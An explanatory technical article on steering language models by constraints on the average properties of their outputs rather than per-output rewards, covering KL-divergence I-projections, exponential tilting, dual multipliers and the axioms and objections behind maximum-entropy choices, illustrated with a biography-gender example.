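# Specifying AI behaviour by constraints on the output distribution instead of rewards on single outputs

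## What a requirement on a population of outputs is

A language model produces text partly by chance, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time. Training changes how likely each answer is. In most methods, a person or a program scores one answer at a time, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. In another approach, developers state what should be true of the outputs on average, then look for the model that meets those requirements while staying as close as possible to the one they already have. The mathematics goes back to work by the physicist Edwin Jaynes in 1957, and its use on modern language models dates from about 2020.

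Generated biographies show why anyone would want such a requirement. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, counted whom GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote about after further training on Wikipedia biographies. Only about 7% of its biographies were of women, while 19.5% were of people in sports and 1.5% were of people in science. A reader who saw only one of these texts, such as the life of a male footballer, would have no reason to mark it down, because the complaint is about proportions across the whole set. Khalifa and colleagues set a target that half the biographies be of women, which is open to debate, and their training reached it only in part.

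### Features, averages and rewards

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are word fragments. Every possible text x has a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. If a model answers "flip a coin" with heads 60% of the time and tails 40% of the time, those two numbers are its output distribution for that prompt. "Output distribution" also covers the average of these distributions over a stated mix of prompts. The base model a is the model before the adjustment under discussion, and a(x) is the probability it gives to x.

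A feature φ turns an output into a number. Often the number is 1 if the output has some property and 0 if it doesn't, but it can also be a length in words or a classifier's score. The average of a feature under a distribution is a moment, E[φ(x)]. For a 0-or-1 feature, the moment is the share of outputs with the property. For example, if φ(x) is 1 for biographies of women, the moment under the Wikipedia model is about 0.07. A moment constraint requires a moment to equal a target, such as E[φ(x)] = 0.5, or to stay on one side of it. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, use the same definition outside language, for example with protein models that produce helices and strands at frequencies unusual in natural proteins.

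Khalifa and colleagues give an example that combines a requirement on each output with a requirement on the population: all outputs should be about sports, and half should mention a female character. The first is a pointwise constraint, which a single text about cookery breaks, while the second is a moment constraint, which no single text can meet or break. If φ₁(x) is 1 when text x is about sports and 0 otherwise, and φ₂(x) does the same for mentioning a female character, the requirements are E[φ₁(x)] = 1 and E[φ₂(x)] = 0.5. An average of zeros and ones equals 1 only if every output the model can produce scores 1, so this pointwise constraint is a moment constraint whose target is the maximum value.

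A per-output reward r(x) is formally another feature, since it is a number computed from one output. In practice it may come from a program that checks answers, or from a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training with a reward aims to raise the feature's average as far as possible, whereas a constraint aims to bring it to a stated value. These aims coincide for sports because the target is already the maximum, and Khalifa and colleagues note that such a feature can serve directly as the reward. For female characters the target is lower, but a reward of 1 for each text that mentions one has its highest average when every text does.

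Maximising average reward can also leave many models tied for best. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, whose probabilities under the base model are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A checker accepts only the first three, so the base model's average reward is 0.5. A model that always gives the first output earns the maximum average reward of 1, but so does a model that keeps all three accepted outputs in their original proportions, with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Korbak observes that when one output scores higher than all others, the model with the highest average reward produces only that output. This is an extreme form of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few kinds when many would be equally good.

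The usual remedy is to penalize distance from the base model a, measured by KL divergence. This divergence, D(p‖a), is the average of log(p(x)/a(x)) over outputs x sampled from the new model p, and it is zero when the two models are identical. In Dymetman's example, the model that keeps all three accepted outputs doubles the probability of each, so its divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The model that always gives the same answer multiplies that answer's probability by ten, so its divergence is log 10, or about 2.30.

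KL-regularised reward maximisation chooses p to maximise E[r(x)] − β·D(p‖a), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving p away from the base model a. At β = 0.1, the model with three answers scores 0.93, the model with one answer 0.77 and the base model 0.5. Dymetman describes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the dominant algorithm for training on answers that a program can check, as a method for this objective, though some recent work drops the KL term.

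The KL term makes the distinction between rewards and constraints less sharp. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define a target distribution. Suppose the biography model earns a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has women in 17% of biographies at β = 1 and in 92% at β = 0.2. Some value in between gives exactly half, but the objective doesn't specify half as a target, so whoever sets β has to find the value that produces it.

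### Every draw or on average, every prompt or on average

The phrase "half of all biographies" doesn't specify which prompts the biographies answer. A requirement can hold for every draw (one output from one prompt) or only on average over draws. It can also hold for every prompt or only on average over prompts. People often confuse these two choices, but all four combinations are possible.

| | For every draw | On average over draws |
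|---|---|---|
| **For every prompt** | No answer to any prompt is harmful. | Whatever coin a prompt describes, the share of heads matches that coin's stated bias. |
| **On average over prompts** | On at least 99% of arithmetic questions, the model gives the right answer every time. | Across all prompts and answers together, at most one answer in a million is harmful. |

Safety training commonly averages over prompts and answers at once. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, learns a score for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm. In the form given by *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), it limits the expected cost over prompts and answers together. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that a model can meet such a limit and still give unsafe answers. Suppose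 any cost above 0 counts as unsafe, and the answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 while the answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". They also experimented on a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe.

Part of the trouble is that the scale gives extra credit for being very safe. A feature that is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise gives no such credit, so a limit of one in a million does limit how often harm occurs. But it doesn't restrict which prompts get harmful answers. A model could give a harmful answer to one particular prompt every time and stay within the limit, provided users send that prompt less than once in a million requests.

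Peng and colleagues respond by requiring a cost of at most 0 for every pair of prompt and answer. Their abstract describes the constraints as "imposed on every prompt", which could also mean a weaker limit on each prompt's average cost. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, with costs of −10 and 5, its average is −2.5. It would satisfy the weaker limit even though half of its answers would be unsafe.

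Other tasks can only be specified by an average over draws, taken separately for each prompt. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small language model to flip a coin that comes up heads 0.5% of the time. The model put 67.8% of its probability on heads. Either answer is legitimate, so the error lies entirely in how often each appears. Averaging over prompts as well could hide such errors, because a model that ignored the stated bias and answered "heads" half the time would look perfect on any set of coins whose biases averaged one half.

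The same loophole exists for biographies. A model could reach 50% women overall by making every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, if the prompts asked for equal numbers of each. Applying the target to every prompt would not work either, because half of the responses to a request for a biography of Napoleon would then have to be about a woman.

Google made a mistake of this second sort with its Gemini app in early 2024. In the company's own account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explains that Google had tuned the app to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and requests for people in particular historical settings produced inaccurate pictures. Google paused the generation of images of people. Raghavan doesn't mention a numerical target,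 but anyone who sets one must also say which prompts it covers. For biographies, it might sensibly cover each prompt that leaves the person's gender open.

### Targets for averages or scores for single outputs

There is no reason to expect that fairness, diversity and safety are all better stated as targets for averages, or all as scores for single outputs. No single biography can show that a model's biographies are skewed towards one group. A lack of variety is also invisible in a single output, since a joke can be good even if the model tells the same one to everyone. But a single output can be harmful enough to object to, such as one set of working instructions for a poison.

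Khalifa and colleagues write that techniques that maximise rewards for individual outputs are "incapable of enforcing" collective statistical properties, such as averages. Smith and colleagues likewise say that methods which score samples do not address their problem, since the constraint applies to the distribution. Korbak makes the weaker claim that such constraints "cannot be easily defined" where a reward comes from a single sequence. He grants that one could reward whatever is under-represented and stop training once the balance looks right, but he calls this unprincipled and doubts that it extends easily to several constraints at once.

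Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, is a much more general claim on the other side. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021 that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. If Sutton's hypothesis is right, some reward should express a developer's goal that half of all biographies be of women.

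Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences the hypothesis covers. One of their conditions, independence, applies directly to the biographies. It requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B also likes a lottery between A and C at least as much as the same lottery between B and C. Suppose a developer is indifferent between a model that writes only about women and a model that writes only about men, but prefers a model that flips a fair coin between the two. This preference violates independence, which implies that the coin-flipping model can be no better than either of the others. An average of a per-output reward therefore cannot rank the coin-flipping model above both unless the objective includes something else, such as the KL term.

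Another option is to let the score depend on more than one output. Arabi and colleagues score each coin flip during training based on how often the other flips in the same batch came out the same way, so the score for heads falls as heads becomes too common. This is not a per-output reward in the strict sense, because it can't be computed from one flip alone.

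## How moment constraints pick out one distribution

A requirement that half of all biographies be of women leaves most of a model's behaviour open. A model could meet it with only two texts, a biography of Marie Curie and one of Napoleon, each produced half the time, or with millions of different biographies. Of all the distributions that meet the target, the usual choice is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszár, 1975) called this distribution the I-projection.

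If the base distribution u is uniform over N outputs, then D(p‖u) = log N − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out it is. The closest distribution that meets the constraints is therefore the one with maximum entropy. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed maximum entropy as a rule for inferring probabilities from partial knowledge, because the result is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Jaynes applied the rule to beliefs about physical systems, but a developer deciding what a model should do solves the same minimisation problem.

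### The distributions that meet the targets

Suppose the biography model has only four possible outputs: biographies of a female athlete, a woman in another field, a male athlete and a man in another field. Their base probabilities are 0.010, 0.064, 0.185 and 0.741. The totals for women (7.4%) and sports (19.5%) match what Khalifa and colleagues measured, but the four-way split is hypothetical.

A distribution over four outputs is a list of four non-negative numbers that add up to one. All such lists together form a solid tetrahedron. Each corner represents a model that always gives the same output. Requiring half the biographies to be of women gives a linear equation in which the first two numbers add up to 0.5. Its solutions form a flat slice through the tetrahedron. A second requirement, say on sports, cuts the slice down to a line segment. For real language models, the space has almost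 as many dimensions as there are possible texts, but the geometry is the same.

The slice is convex, which means that any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. If two models each write about women half the time, so does a system that flips a coin to choose between them. The slice is also flat, so moving from one distribution in it towards another, or directly away from it, keeps the average on target until some probability reaches zero. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, call such a set a linear family.

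If the number of outputs is finite, the base model a gives each of them nonzero probability, and at least one distribution meets the moment targets, then exactly one distribution that meets them is closest to a, as measured by the divergence D(p‖a). A closest distribution exists because the set of distributions that meet the targets includes its boundary and the divergence varies continuously across the set. There is only one because D(p‖a) is strictly convex in p. If two distributions tied for closest, an even mixture of them would also meet the targets and would be closer than either.

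### Deriving the exponential tilt

Lagrange multipliers give the form of the solution. The unknowns are the probabilities p(x), one for each output. The constraints are that each feature φᵢ has its target average μᵢ and that the probabilities add up to one. Give each feature constraint a multiplier λᵢ, give the last constraint a multiplier ν, and look for a stationary point of

Σ p(x) log(p(x)/a(x)) − Σᵢ λᵢ (Σ p(x)φᵢ(x) − μᵢ) − ν (Σ p(x) − 1).

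Differentiating with respect to a single p(x) and setting the result to zero gives

log(p(x)/a(x)) + 1 − Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x) − ν = 0.

The terms 1 and ν are the same for every output, so they only affect the overall scale. Writing λ·φ(x) for the sum of the λᵢφᵢ(x), the solution is

p(x) = a(x)·exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = E_a[exp(λ·φ(x))].

This is the exponential tilt. Z(λ) is the average of exp(λ·φ(x)) under the base model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The constraints determine λ.

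The calculation ignores the requirement that probabilities can't be negative, but exponentials are positive, so the answer meets it anyway. Csiszár and Shields show that the closest distribution can't lie on an edge of the slice, where some probabilities are zero, unless the constraints force it to. Suppose the closest distribution never produced some output that another acceptable distribution does produce. Moving slightly towards that other distribution would reduce the divergence, because p log p is infinitely steep at p = 0. The I-projection therefore gives positive probability to every output that the targets permit.

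### From 7.4% to 50%

The biography example has one feature, equal to 1 for women and 0 for men. The tilt multiplies the weight of each woman's biography by exp(λ) and leaves each man's unchanged. After division by Z, the share of women is 0.074·exp(λ) / (0.074·exp(λ) + 0.926). Setting this to one half gives exp(λ) = 0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5, so λ ≈ 2.53. For any 0-or-1 feature with base share s and target share μ, Smith and colleagues derive λ = log[μ(1 − s) / ((1 − μ)s)], which is the change in the feature's log-odds.

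In the four-output example, the result is as follows.

| Output | Base model | I-projection |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, sports | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| Woman, other field | 0.064 | 0.432 |
| Man, sports | 0.185 | 0.100 |
| Man, other field | 0.741 | 0.400 |

Every woman's biography is now about 6.76 times as likely as in the base model, and every man's is about 0.54 times as likely. The biography of the woman in another field is still 6.4 times as likely as that of the woman athlete. In a real model with a vast number of possible texts, two outputs with the same feature value also receive the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Among biographies of women, the tilted model has the same mix of professions, lengths and phrasings as the base model.

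The overall mix of professions changes, though. The share of sports biographies falls from 19.5% to 16.7%, because women in this example are less often athletes than men and nobody set a target for sports.

The divergence is the average log of the factor by which probabilities changed: 0.5·ln(6.76) + 0.5·ln(0.54) ≈ 0.65 nats (the unit of divergence for natural logs). It depends only on the two shares, 7.4% and 50%, so it also applies to the full biography model.

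Features don't have to be 0 or 1. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, considers an impurity atom that may sit at any of many sites along a crystal. Experiments have shown that cos(kx), where x is the atom's position, averages 0.3, whereas it would average about 0 if all sites were equally likely. The maximum entropy solution weights each site by exp(λ·cos(kx)), with λ = 0.63. This modest constraint barely changes the average of sin²(kx), which is 0.48 under this distribution and 0.50 when all sites are equally likely.

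### Why no other distribution is as close

Setting derivatives to zero finds a candidate. A short calculation proves that the candidate is the minimum, and the same calculation supplies most of the remaining theory. Take any multipliers λ at all, call the resulting tilt p_λ, and let c be any distribution that meets the targets. By the definition of the tilt,

log(p_λ(x)/a(x)) = λ·φ(x) − log Z(λ).

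Now average both sides over outputs drawn from c. The left side becomes D(c‖a) − D(c‖p_λ). On the right, the average of φ under c is μ, since c meets the targets. This gives

D(c‖a) = D(c‖p_λ) + λ·μ − log Z(λ).

Suppose that some choice of λ makes the tilt itself meet the targets, and call that tilt p. The equation must then hold for c = p, and since D(p‖p) = 0, it reduces to D(p‖a) = λ·μ − log Z(λ). Substituting this back gives, for every c that meets the targets,

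D(c‖a) = D(c‖p) + D(p‖a).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. Any c other than p is therefore further from the base model than p is, by exactly D(c‖p), so p is the unique closest distribution that satisfies the constraints.

In the example, a model could write about women half the time but always pick the woman athlete, while keeping the men in their usual proportions. Its divergence from the base model is about 1.65 nats, the sum of its divergence from the I-projection (1.00) and the I-projection's divergence from the base model (0.65). The extra 1.00 comes from limiting the women's biographies to athletes, which the target doesn't require.

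Csiszár compares the identity to Pythagoras' theorem. The squared distance from a point to any point on a plane is the squared length of the perpendicular to the plane plus the squared distance from the foot of the perpendicular to the second point. KL divergence behaves like squared distance, so the two terms add without being squared. Csiszár stresses that the divergence is not a true distance. For example, D(c‖a) and D(a‖c) generally differ.

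Developers can also use the identity to add constraints in stages. Suppose they have found the I-projection p of the base model a for a target on women, and then add a target on sports. For every distribution c that meets both targets, D(c‖a) exceeds D(c‖p) by the same constant, D(p‖a), so the same c minimises both. Developers can therefore project p onto the set of distributions that meet both targets and get the same answer as if they had started again from a.

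Adding a constraint can change the multipliers for the existing ones, although Khalifa and colleagues infer that the old values can be carried over directly. In the four-output example, requiring 50% sports as well as 50% women raises the multiplier for women from 2.53 to about 2.68. Extra weight on sports favours men in this model, so the weight on women has to rise to compensate. The old value is still a sensible starting point, and it stays exactly right if, for example, the two features are statistically independent under the base model.

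### Finding the multipliers

The equation for an arbitrary λ has another use. Since D(c‖p_λ) can't be negative,

D(c‖a) ≥ λ·μ − log E_a[exp(λ·φ(x))]

for every choice of λ and every c that meets the targets. The right side contains no c. It gives a floor under the divergence of every acceptable distribution, and each λ gives a different floor. The dual problem is to find the λ with the highest one. When a tilt meets the targets, its multipliers give a floor equal to D(p‖a), so the maximum of the dual problem equals the minimum of the original problem.

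The dual problem is far smaller than the original because it has one unknown per constraint instead of one per possible text. For the biographies, the only unknown is λ, and the function to maximise is 0.5λ − ln(0.074·exp(λ) + 0.926). Its value is 0.613 at λ = 2 and 0.619 at λ = 3, and it peaks at λ = 2.53 with a value of 0.647, the divergence found above.

The slope of the dual function shows whether to raise or lower λᵢ. Differentiating log Z(λ) with respect to λᵢ gives the average of φᵢ under the tilted model p_λ, a relation Jaynes used in his formulation. The slope is therefore μᵢ minus that average, and it is zero exactly when the tilted model meets the constraint. At λ = 2 the tilted model writes about women 37% of the time, which is below target, so λ should go up, while at λ = 3 the share is 62%, so λ should come down.

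This search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global, because the function is concave. For a single feature, its second derivative is minus the variance of φ under p_λ, so it is never positive. For several features, the matrix of second derivatives is minus the features' covariance matrix. The second derivative along any direction v is then minus the variance of v·φ, which is also never positive.

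The function is flat in some directions if constraints repeat one another. For example, a developer might set targets of 50% women and 50% men for a model whose biographies are all about one or the other. Only the difference between the two multipliers then affects the probabilities, so many pairs of multipliers give the I-projection, which is still unique.

With a language model, nobody can average exp(λ·φ(x)) over every possible text, so developers estimate it from samples.

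### What a multiplier measures

Raising φᵢ by one, with the other features held constant, multiplies an output's weight relative to the base model by exp(λᵢ), where λᵢ is the feature's multiplier. This means λ·φ(x) scores single outputs, as a reward does. A positive multiplier makes a feature more common and a negative one makes it rarer. For instance, cutting sports biographies from 19.5% to 10% requires a multiplier of about −0.78. If the base model already meets all the targets, the multipliers can all be zero, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

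Csiszár shows that when the target μᵢ moves slightly, the smallest achievable divergence changes at a rate equal to the multiplier λᵢ. At a target of 50% women, λ is 2.53, so raising the target by one percentage point should add about 0.025 nats. Calculating the divergence at 51% confirms this. The first percentage point above the base share of 7.4% adds only about 0.0007 nats, because the multiplier is zero at the base share.

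| Target share of women | Multiplier λ | Factor exp(λ) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.43 | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 2.53 | 12.5 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 3.63 | 37.5 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 4.72 | 113 | 2.03 |
| 99% | 7.12 | 1,239 | 2.52 |
| 99.9% | 9.43 | 12,501 | 2.59 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 2.60 |

### Targets of 0 or 1

The 100% target in the last row of the table makes the constraint pointwise, and no exponential tilt meets it. A tilt multiplies each probability by a positive number, so any output the base model can produce remains possible, however large λ gets.

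The I-projection still exists, and the tilts approach it as λ grows. It is the base model conditioned on compliance, so biographies of men get probability zero, and the probability of each biography of a woman is divided by 0.074, which preserves their relative probabilities. Its divergence from the base model is −ln(0.074) ≈ 2.60. As the target approaches 100%, the slope of the divergence with respect to the target goes to infinity, but slowly enough that the divergence stays finite.

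*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* gives a form of the theorem that covers every case. Khalifa and colleagues write the solution as

p(x) ∝ a(x)·1[x ∈ S]·exp(λ·φ(x)),

where S is the set of outputs that at least one acceptable distribution produces, and 1[x ∈ S] is 1 inside S and 0 outside it. If all the constraints are pointwise, S is simply the set of compliant outputs. A compliant output belongs to S because a model that always produces it meets the constraints, and an output that breaks a rule can't appear in any acceptable distribution. Every feature then equals 1 throughout S, so the exponential factor is the same for all of its members and cancels out.

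A simple but wasteful way to sample from such a distribution is to draw from the base model and discard every text that breaks the rule. Khalifa and colleagues did this for texts that contain the word "amazing". They drew a million sequences from a small version of GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that had the word. Each of these was an exact draw from the I-projection.

Some developers will want to mix the two kinds of constraint. Suppose every biography must be about sports and half must be about women. The multiplier for sports goes to infinity, while the one for women stays finite. By the argument about stages, the solution discards every biography that isn't about sports and then tilts the rest. In the four-output model, women make up only 5.1% of the sports biographies, so the multiplier for women is ln(0.185/0.010) ≈ 2.92 instead of 2.53. Khalifa and colleagues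 cap the infinite multipliers at large finite values and find that this gives a good approximation.

Targets can also lie on a boundary when none of them is 0 or 1. Suppose 30% of biographies must be of women and 30% must be of women scientists. Together, these targets rule out biographies of women who aren't scientists, so no tilt with finite multipliers can meet both. Smith and colleagues' condition for a finite solution excludes such cases. It requires the target to lie in the interior of the convex set of all combinations of averages that reweighting the base model can produce. From an interior point, the averages can move at least slightly in any direction the features allow. The pair (30%, 30%) fails because the share of women scientists can't rise unless the share of women does too.

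### Limits instead of exact targets

Many requirements set a limit, such as "at least half" or "at most one in a million". The distributions that meet a limit include the flat slice where it is met exactly and everything on one side of that slice. This set is still convex, and exactly one distribution in it is closest to the base model. With a single limit, a base model that already complies is its own I-projection, with λ = 0. Otherwise, the I-projection meets the limit exactly and is the same as for an equality constraint. For example, requiring "at least half" women would leave a base model with 60% women unchanged, whereas requiring "exactly half" would reduce the share to 50%.

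When there are several limits, one that the base model already meets can still constrain the solution. Suppose the four-output model must have at least 50% women and at least 18% sports. The base model meets the sports requirement with 19.5%, but imposing only the women requirement lowers sports to 16.7%. Both limits therefore constrain the solution, and both multipliers are positive. In general, a minimum has a multiplier of zero or more, a maximum has a multiplier of zero or less, and any limit that the solution meets with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

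For limits, the Pythagorean identity becomes the inequality D(c‖a) ≥ D(c‖p) + D(p‖a). Csiszár and Shields prove it by mixing a small amount of some acceptable c into p. The mixture is also acceptable, so its divergence from the base model can't be lower than that of p. The initial rate of change of this divergence therefore can't be negative, and rearranging that condition gives the inequality. In a flat slice, we can also move from p directly away from c, so the rate must be zero and the inequality becomes an identity again.

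Suppose a model is required to write about women at least half the time and does so 75% of the time, with relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. Its divergence from the base model is 1.41 nats. This is more than the sum of the I-projection's divergence from the base model (0.65 nats) and this model's divergence from the I-projection (0.13 nats), which is 0.78 nats.

### When there is no solution

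Some targets are impossible to meet, either alone or together. No share can be 110%, and no model can write about women in 30% of its biographies and about women scientists in 40%. The set of acceptable distributions is then empty, and the dual function has no upper bound. With a target share of 1.1, for example, the function 1.1λ − ln(0.074·exp(λ) + 0.926) grows by about 0.1 for each unit of λ once λ is large. With a target of exactly 1, the function also keeps rising, but it approaches a limit of 2.60. Multipliers that grow without limit are therefore a sign that the targets are either at the boundary of what is possible or beyond it, and these cases can be distinguished by whether the dual function levels off.

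Targets can also be consistent but require something the base model never does. If a(x) = 0 and p(x) is positive, then D(p‖a) is infinite. Tilting can't make that output possible, since zero times any factor is zero. Csiszár's existence theorem therefore requires at least one acceptable distribution at a finite divergence from the base. If the biography model had no chance of writing about a woman, no reweighting would produce such a biography, and the developer would have to train the model on new material first.

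Khalifa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the base model gives every sequence, up to some maximum length, a positive probability. Requiring a rare output still moves the distribution far from the base model. By their count, "US" appears in about 7 in 1,000 of GPT-2's texts and "Wikileaks" in about 8 in 100,000. Requiring the word in every text therefore leads to a KL divergence from GPT-2 of at least 4.96 nats for "US" and 9.43 for "Wikileaks".

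Without a maximum length, there may also be no closest distribution. Suppose a base model could write texts of any length n, with probabilities proportional to 1/n³, and a developer wanted a higher average length. Giving a tiny probability to one enormously long text would raise the average enough. The longer that text, the less probability it would need, and the divergence from the base model could be made arbitrarily small without reaching zero. So some distributions would meet the target, but none of them would be the closest. Tilting towards longer texts would fail too, because the sum that defines Z(λ) would be infinite for every positive λ. Csiszár's conditions for unbounded features exclude this case, and it can't arise when the number of possible outputs is finite.

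## Reasons for and against taking the closest distribution

Exactly one of the distributions that meet a set of targets has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, but that doesn't mean a developer should want it. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about whether to choose the closest distribution, mostly for cases where someone learns that an average has a certain value and has to revise their beliefs to fit. A developer who decides that half of all biographies should be of women is choosing the average rather than learning it. Some of the best-known objections then fail, although the side effects that prompted them can still occur.

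### Axioms for a consistent choice

Shore and Johnson (1980), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, concluded that minimising KL divergence is the only method for choosing a distribution that meets four conditions any consistent method should meet. The method should give a single answer, and relabelling the outputs shouldn't change it. The result should also be the same whether the method handles separate groups of outputs one at a time or together, and whether it handles independent systems separately or jointly.

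Csiszár derived the same rule from different axioms in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (1991) and later summarised them in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008). Some of the axioms are hard to dispute, such as the requirement that a base model stay unchanged if it already meets the constraints. Two others rule out the main alternatives to KL divergence.

Under one axiom, weak scaling, two outputs should share probability in their original proportions if the only requirement is that they have a certain combined probability. Least squares, which minimises Σ(p(x) − a(x))², violates this axiom. In the four-output biography model, it reaches 50% women by adding 0.213 to the probability of each woman's biography and reducing the probability of male athletes to zero. In a real language model, it would add as much probability to an incoherent text about a woman as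 to a fluent one.

The other axiom, transitivity, requires that imposing targets in stages give the same result as imposing them all at once. The reversed divergence D(a‖p) satisfies weak scaling but not transitivity. Suppose a developer wants 50% women and 50% sports. Minimising D(a‖p) under both targets at once makes 38% of the biographies about women athletes, but imposing the target for women first and adding the sports target later makes it 23%. With D(p‖a), it is 22% either way. Developers often revise a model several times, so this is a practical reason to use KL divergence in the usual direction.

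Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argued that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. In his view, the reasonable part of the consistency conditions also allows a wider family of rules based on Rényi entropies, which have an extra parameter and include the usual entropy as a special case. Korbel and Jizba (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, likewise found that Shore and Johnson's axioms allow a one-parameter class of entropies.

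Much of the dispute concerns independent systems. Suppose each response contains a biography and a poem, which the base model writes independently. It writes about women 7.4% of the time and produces sonnets 10% of the time, and the developer wants 50% of each. The I-projection keeps the two choices independent, so 25% of responses contain both a woman's biography and a sonnet. Minimising the Rényi divergence of order 2 instead would reduce that share to 8%, so women's biographies would rarely come with sonnets, even though the developer did not request this. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues made the same kind of complaint about another group of alternative entropies in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (2013).

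Somazzi (2025) objects in *Generalized Maximum Entropy* that many real systems are strongly correlated, so a rule that relies on independence is often wrong. This objection is serious when one starts from a uniform distribution and knows only a few averages. It matters less for a language model, because the base model already contains correlations and the I-projection carries them over. In the four-output model, the odds that a woman's biography is about sports are 0.63 times the odds for a man's, both before and after the I-projection onto 50% women and 50% sports. Csiszár's derivation from transitivity and weak scaling also avoids the disputed axiom.

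### How much the choice of divergence matters

KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, a family Csiszár introduced in the 1960s. Each f-divergence averages a convex function of the ratio p(x)/a(x) under the base model. The family includes the reversed KL divergence and the χ² divergence, which averages (p(x)/a(x) − 1)² and has the same minimiser as the Rényi divergence of order 2.

When the only constraint is an exact target for one 0-or-1 feature, the same distribution minimises every f-divergence from the original model. Suppose the target is 50% women. Combining outputs into groups never increases an f-divergence, so the full divergence is at least the divergence between the two distributions' shares of women and men. The target fixes that lower limit, and multiplying all the probabilities within each group by the same factor reaches it. A developer with only this target therefore doesn't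 have to choose between f-divergences.

With overlapping targets, the choice matters a great deal. The table shows the closest distributions with 50% women and 50% sports.

| Divergence minimised | Woman, sports | Woman, other field | Man, sports | Man, other field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, D(p‖a) | 22% | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Reversed KL, D(a‖p) | 38% | 12% | 12% | 38% |
| χ² | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |

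Only 1% of the base model's biographies are of women athletes. The χ² divergence heavily penalizes large increases in rare outputs, so it keeps this share low. Reversed KL mainly penalizes large reductions in common outputs, so it limits the fall in the share of men in other fields, who make up 74% of the base model's biographies. Meeting the two targets then requires a higher share of women athletes. A developer who has a view about these shares should set a target for them.

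### Batches that meet the target by luck

A different argument for the I-projection is based on what the base model's outputs look like when they happen to meet the target. Suppose someone draws a batch of 100 biographies from the base model, keeps it if exactly 50 are of women, and otherwise discards it and draws another. The chance of keeping any given batch is about 6 in 10³⁰, so this is only a thought experiment.

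A biography picked at random from a surviving batch is about a woman with probability one half. Among the women's biographies, the mix of professions and phrasings is the same as in the base model. The biography therefore follows exactly the distribution that the I-projection gives. Two biographies from the same batch are almost independent. The chance that both are about women is 24.7%, compared with 25% for independent draws, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the batch grows.

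If a feature has more than two values, even the distribution of a single draw only approaches the I-projection as the number of draws grows. *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) proved this for fair dice, among other cases. If two dice average 4.5, each is equally likely to show 3, 4, 5 or 6, so the chance that a given die shows a six is 25%. With four dice averaging 4.5, the chance is 31%, and it approaches 35%, the maximum entropy value, as the number of dice grows.

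Their proof uses the exponential tilt. Tilting the dice towards high numbers multiplies the probability of every sequence with the same total by the same factor, so it doesn't change the probabilities of the sequences given the total. They can therefore choose the tilt that makes 4.5 the expected average. Because that average is then unsurprising, learning that many such dice have it barely changes the probabilities for any one of them.

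*Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (Csiszár, 1984) extended the result to more general convex sets of acceptable distributions and showed that the conditioned draws behave like independent draws from the I-projection. *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszár, Cover and Choi, 1987) extended the result to averages over pairs of successive draws. In that case the limit is a Markov chain, in which each draw depends on the one before.

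The theorems need some technical conditions. Van Campenhout and Cover give the example of draws that can only be 0, π or 5. If the draws average exactly π, every draw must be π, however many there are.

These results show developers concretely what it means to change the average and leave everything else alone. The argument is persuasive to those who trust the rest of the base model. A developer who thinks the 7.4% reflects a wider problem with how the model portrays women has less reason to want the texts it would produce by chance.

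### A guarantee for any intended distribution

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe a game between a forecaster and Nature. The forecaster assigns a probability to every outcome. Nature then draws an outcome x from some distribution that meets the constraints, and the forecaster loses −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the forecaster assigned to x. The forecaster minimises the worst-case expected loss by choosing the maximum entropy distribution.

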